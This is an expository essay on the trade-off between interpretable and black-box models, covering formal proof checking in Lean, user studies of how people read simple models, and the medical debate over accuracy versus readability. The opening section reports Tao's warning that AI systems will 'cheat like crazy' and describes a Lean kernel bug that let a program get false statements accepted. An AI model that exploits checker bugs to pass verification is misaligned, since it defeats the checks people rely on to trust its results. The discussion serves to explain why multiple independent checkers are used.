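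Second, the kernel may contain a mistake. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. According to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published a fake disproof, produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report. Tao also warned that AI systems will "cheat like crazy" to reach a goal, so a bug could matter even if no honest mathematician would stumble on it.

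The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Few labels in machine learning get this much scrutiny. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, though it had another one that Kumar showed how to exploit at the same time. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that, for the Riemann proof, nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no error.

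Formal proof therefore lets people trust a model's answer without understanding the model, which removes one reason for accepting a less capable but readable one. Rudin and colleagues say interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can verify a result afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart. As with AlphaFold, the lack of a readable alternative doesn't show that the model had to be opaque. Formal proof also can't check answers to most of the problems where the trade-off is disputed, such as whether a patient is safe to send home.

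A certificate also doesn't give mathematicians everything they want. A person can inspect any step of the Riemann proof but can't take in all 17 million lines, just as someone can read any single tree in a boosted ensemble but can't follow the whole. TecnoAndroid cites the mathematician James Maynard's point that showing a theorem is true is not the same as explaining why. Someone still has to find the essential ideas in the code.

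## Whether an interpretable model leads to better decisions

A formally checked proof is safe to use even if nobody understands it. A model's advice about a student or a patient has no such guarantee, so the person who receives it has to judge when to follow it. Supporters of interpretable models expect people to judge better when they can see how the model works. This assumes that people understand simple models, and that understanding a model helps them make better decisions with it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, with mostly discouraging results.

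### Whether people understand simple models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. In the first, a school that can tutor a quarter of its students wants to know which ones will fail their final year. The data cover 1,044 Portuguese students. In the second, a tax office that can inspect a quarter of houses wants to know which ones would sell for at least $645,000. The data cover 21,613 sales in King County, Washington.

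They tuned three black boxes and four interpretable models on each problem. Precision here is the share of correct cases among those a model flags within its top quarter:

| Problem | Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Students | Decision tree | 82% | 58% |
| Houses | XGBoost | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
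| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

The best interpretable model was one percentage point less accurate than the best black box on both problems. Its precision for houses was seven points lower, which Bell and colleagues treat as a real advantage for black boxes when resources are limited. But XGBoost found 77% of the expensive houses, only three points more than the best interpretable models. About a quarter of the houses were expensive, so if XGBoost had flagged a quarter of all houses, its precision would also have been about 77%. Its high precision probably means that it flagged fewer than that.

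The near-tie on the student data also has a weakness, because the columns for absences and failed classes included the final year itself, which made the outcome easier for every model to predict. Bell and colleagues think this did no harm because both kinds of model benefited, but it could still hide a gap between them if the simple models benefited more.

They then surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. They also saw one black box, a random forest with or without explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Everyone got a ranking of the inputs by importance. For each model, people were asked how it would classify one student or house, and which input affected its predictions most overall.

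Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, and people in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People had the most trouble with the tree on the second task. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose the same input, while most of the 76 who saw the tree were split among three. Many of those who saw the tree picked an input from the top of the diagram or the end of a branch. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television.

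The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each person answered each question only once per model, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The importance ranking also meant that nobody saw a completely unexplained black box. More seriously, people can often predict a model's answer by common sense, for example that it will flag a student with poor grades. Reading the model matters most when it does something few people would guess, such as treating asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia. Four randomly chosen profiles were unlikely to include such a case.

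### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also tested what people did with a model's advice. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. The simplest model started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight features instead of two. Everyone was given the same predictions, but only some people also saw the weights. The experiments therefore tested the effect of how a model was presented, and the "black boxes" were ordinary linear regressions with their weights hidden.

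For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the 1,250 people in the first experiment, on ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the prediction | Distance from the model's advice | Error in the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
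| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely, and their own estimates were no more accurate. People's estimates were far more accurate with any of the models than with none, and would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's prediction.

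The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it clearly too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. There is a second possible reason. People who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate and may have lowered it. If so, they corrected the model partly because they had misunderstood it.

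Later experiments help separate the two explanations. The second repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, and the results were similar. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

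Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the two-feature model with its workings shown as to the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the workings corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less, which supports the idea that the weights distracted them. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A designer can therefore avoid the harm quite easily by adding a warning, or perhaps by asking for the user's own estimate first. Seeing the model's workings did not improve people's estimates in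 any of the four experiments.

### Who benefits from reading a model

Grote and Buchholz cite a 2024 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that people using interpretable models became overconfident in predictions that were obviously wrong. Technical training may not prevent this. An earlier study by Kaur, also cited in the 2021 version of the apartment paper, found that data scientists trusted SHAP and a tool for additive models too much and misused both. The test in which 25 people read an additive model's curves was more encouraging, but it measured understanding rather than decisions.

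Grote and Buchholz warn against applying such results to hospitals or courts, because the participants are usually not experts, have little at stake and have never used the model before. With practice, the information overload might fade. The objection about expertise applies more to the apartment experiments than to Bell's survey, whose participants worked in the relevant fields, although their answers affected no real students. Studies that follow professionals for months would show whether practice helps.

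The apartment experiments are also evidence for interpretability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew from reading the model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms, and they built their test cases around that flaw. Doctors found the asthma error in the additive model in a similar way. A readable model seems to help someone who inspects it carefully before anyone uses it more than someone who has to act on one prediction after another.

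### The charge of a "lethal prejudice"

Alex London defends accurate black boxes in medicine. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that make up for the risks. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) respond in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy could also harm patients, because a model helps a patient only through what doctors do with its output.

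Some doctors may ignore a tool they can't understand. Hatherley and colleagues point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Even if this aversion is only a prejudice, they say, it gives designers a reason to build tools that doctors will use.

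A little arithmetic shows when this argument works. Suppose a doctor is right in a share d of cases, a model is right in a share m, and the doctor follows the model in a share u, chosen at random. Then

accuracy of the decisions = d + u(m − d)

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, a black box 92% and an interpretable model 90%. If the doctor follows the black box in 40% of cases and the interpretable model in 80%, the decisions are right 84.8% of the time with the black box and 88% with the interpretable model. With these accuracies, the interpretable model, though less accurate, leads to better decisions whenever the doctor follows it more than 1.2 times as often as the black box.

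In the apartment experiments, people followed both kinds of model about equally. But those people had agreed to use a model, and the researchers did not test who would adopt one in the first place. Other evidence is mixed. Fazelpour cites a 2019 study in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had made them.

Doctors might also be better at judging when to follow an interpretable model. Suppose the black box makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the interpretable model makes 100. If doctors catch 10 of the black box's mistakes and 40 of the interpretable model's, they are left with 70 errors using the black box and 60 using the interpretable model, provided they don't also reject good advice. The user studies are evidence against this, because participants who saw a model's workings were no better at catching its mistakes, and sometimes worse. Doctors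 might do better, since they know far more about patients than the participants knew about apartments, but that needs testing.

Hatherley and colleagues add that some tools don't need to be very accurate. In a study they cite, one pathologist wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for the pathologist to examine. The managers in the hospital field study accepted the X-ray triage tool for a similar reason. But patients may see things differently. In a study of citizens' juries, participants gave interpretability less weight relative to accuracy in health care than in other settings.

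The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to preferring simple models without evidence of compensating benefits, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could benefit medicine. They disagree mainly about who has to provide the evidence. The current evidence that readability improves decisions is too weak to justify giving up much measured accuracy for that reason alone, but the studies are also too artificial to show that doctors gain nothing.

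### A trade-off in the model and a conflict of values

Fazelpour argues that a less accurate model does not necessarily lead to less accurate decisions. People often treat a choice between two models as a choice between two values, such as correct diagnoses and openness. This can be a mistake because the label may be a poor proxy, or the measure of interpretability may have little to do with trust or safety. The model may also be only one part of a team, and the best team does not always include the most accurate model. For example, a less accurate model that is right where the doctor tends to be wrong can help more than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the doctor.

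An update can also lead to worse decisions even when it makes a model more accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, all of a kind that nurses know to check. The nurses catch half, so 50 get through. An update cuts the mistakes to 70, but 40 of these are in cases where the nurses have learned to trust the model. They miss all 40, along with half of the other 30, so 55 get through. A developer might therefore accept a less accurate update that keeps the model's behaviour familiar.

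Fazelpour uses these possibilities to answer London. He thinks London overlooks the fact that medical models advise human experts in changing conditions. The possibilities are real, but they don't always favour the interpretable model, because a black box's strengths could just as well complement the doctor's. Grote and Buchholz are cautiously sceptical that user studies support the hope that doctors will perform better with an interpretable model than with a more accurate black box.

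Grote and Buchholz ask instead when a real trade-off exists. They set two conditions:

1. The two aims conflict, so that nobody can fully achieve both.
2. The choice is hard, because each option is better in some relevant way and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

A government that tests a policy by random assignment faces a trade-off between reliability and equal treatment. Randomisation gives the most reliable answer, but it leaves some people with a policy that seems worse. There would be no trade-off if another design were equally reliable and treated everyone alike.

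The first condition fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box, which they think happens with some tabular data. It may also fail later, if researchers simplify the black box. The second condition fails when one aim clearly matters more in a given setting. They believe accuracy matters more for AlphaFold, for example.

The second argument, that there is no trade-off when accuracy clearly matters more, is less convincing. A biologist who chooses AlphaFold still gives up an understanding of how proteins fold, even if the choice is easy, so whether this counts as a trade-off is partly a matter of definition. The choice is also easier because laboratories can check the predictions. It is much harder to say that accuracy clearly matters more when a model predicts that a patient can safely be sent home.

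The user studies suggest another way the second condition could fail. If interpretability brings no practical benefit, it is easy to give up for accuracy. Grote and Buchholz accept this in principle, but they would want several meta-analyses of realistic studies before concluding that there is no benefit.

### Scoring decisions

Any such study needs a ground truth. Tests of how well people understand a model have an unusually good one, because the correct answer to "what will this model predict?" is whatever the model predicts. Bell's survey used this kind of ground truth, so it did not measure whether people would have made good decisions.

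The apartment experiments scored people's decisions only where there was a sale price. The apartment with three bathrooms did not exist, so the researchers could measure only how far people moved from the model's prediction, and had to rely on their own judgement that a lower price was better. They could score decisions about a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models also overpriced. People who had seen a model's weights made larger errors on it than people who had not, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

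Decisions in public policy are harder to score. Bell's labels recorded which students failed, but a school with limited tutoring needs to know which students would pass with a tutor. Some students will fail even with a tutor, and a teacher who gives their tutoring places to others may make better decisions than the model's accuracy suggests. Similarly, a tax office gains little from inspecting an expensive house that it has already valued correctly.

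A trial could avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning schools to use an interpretable model, a black box or no model, and comparing how many students pass. Like a breast-screening trial of two AI systems, it would have to be very large, but its results would reflect the help a teacher gave to a student whom the model had missed.
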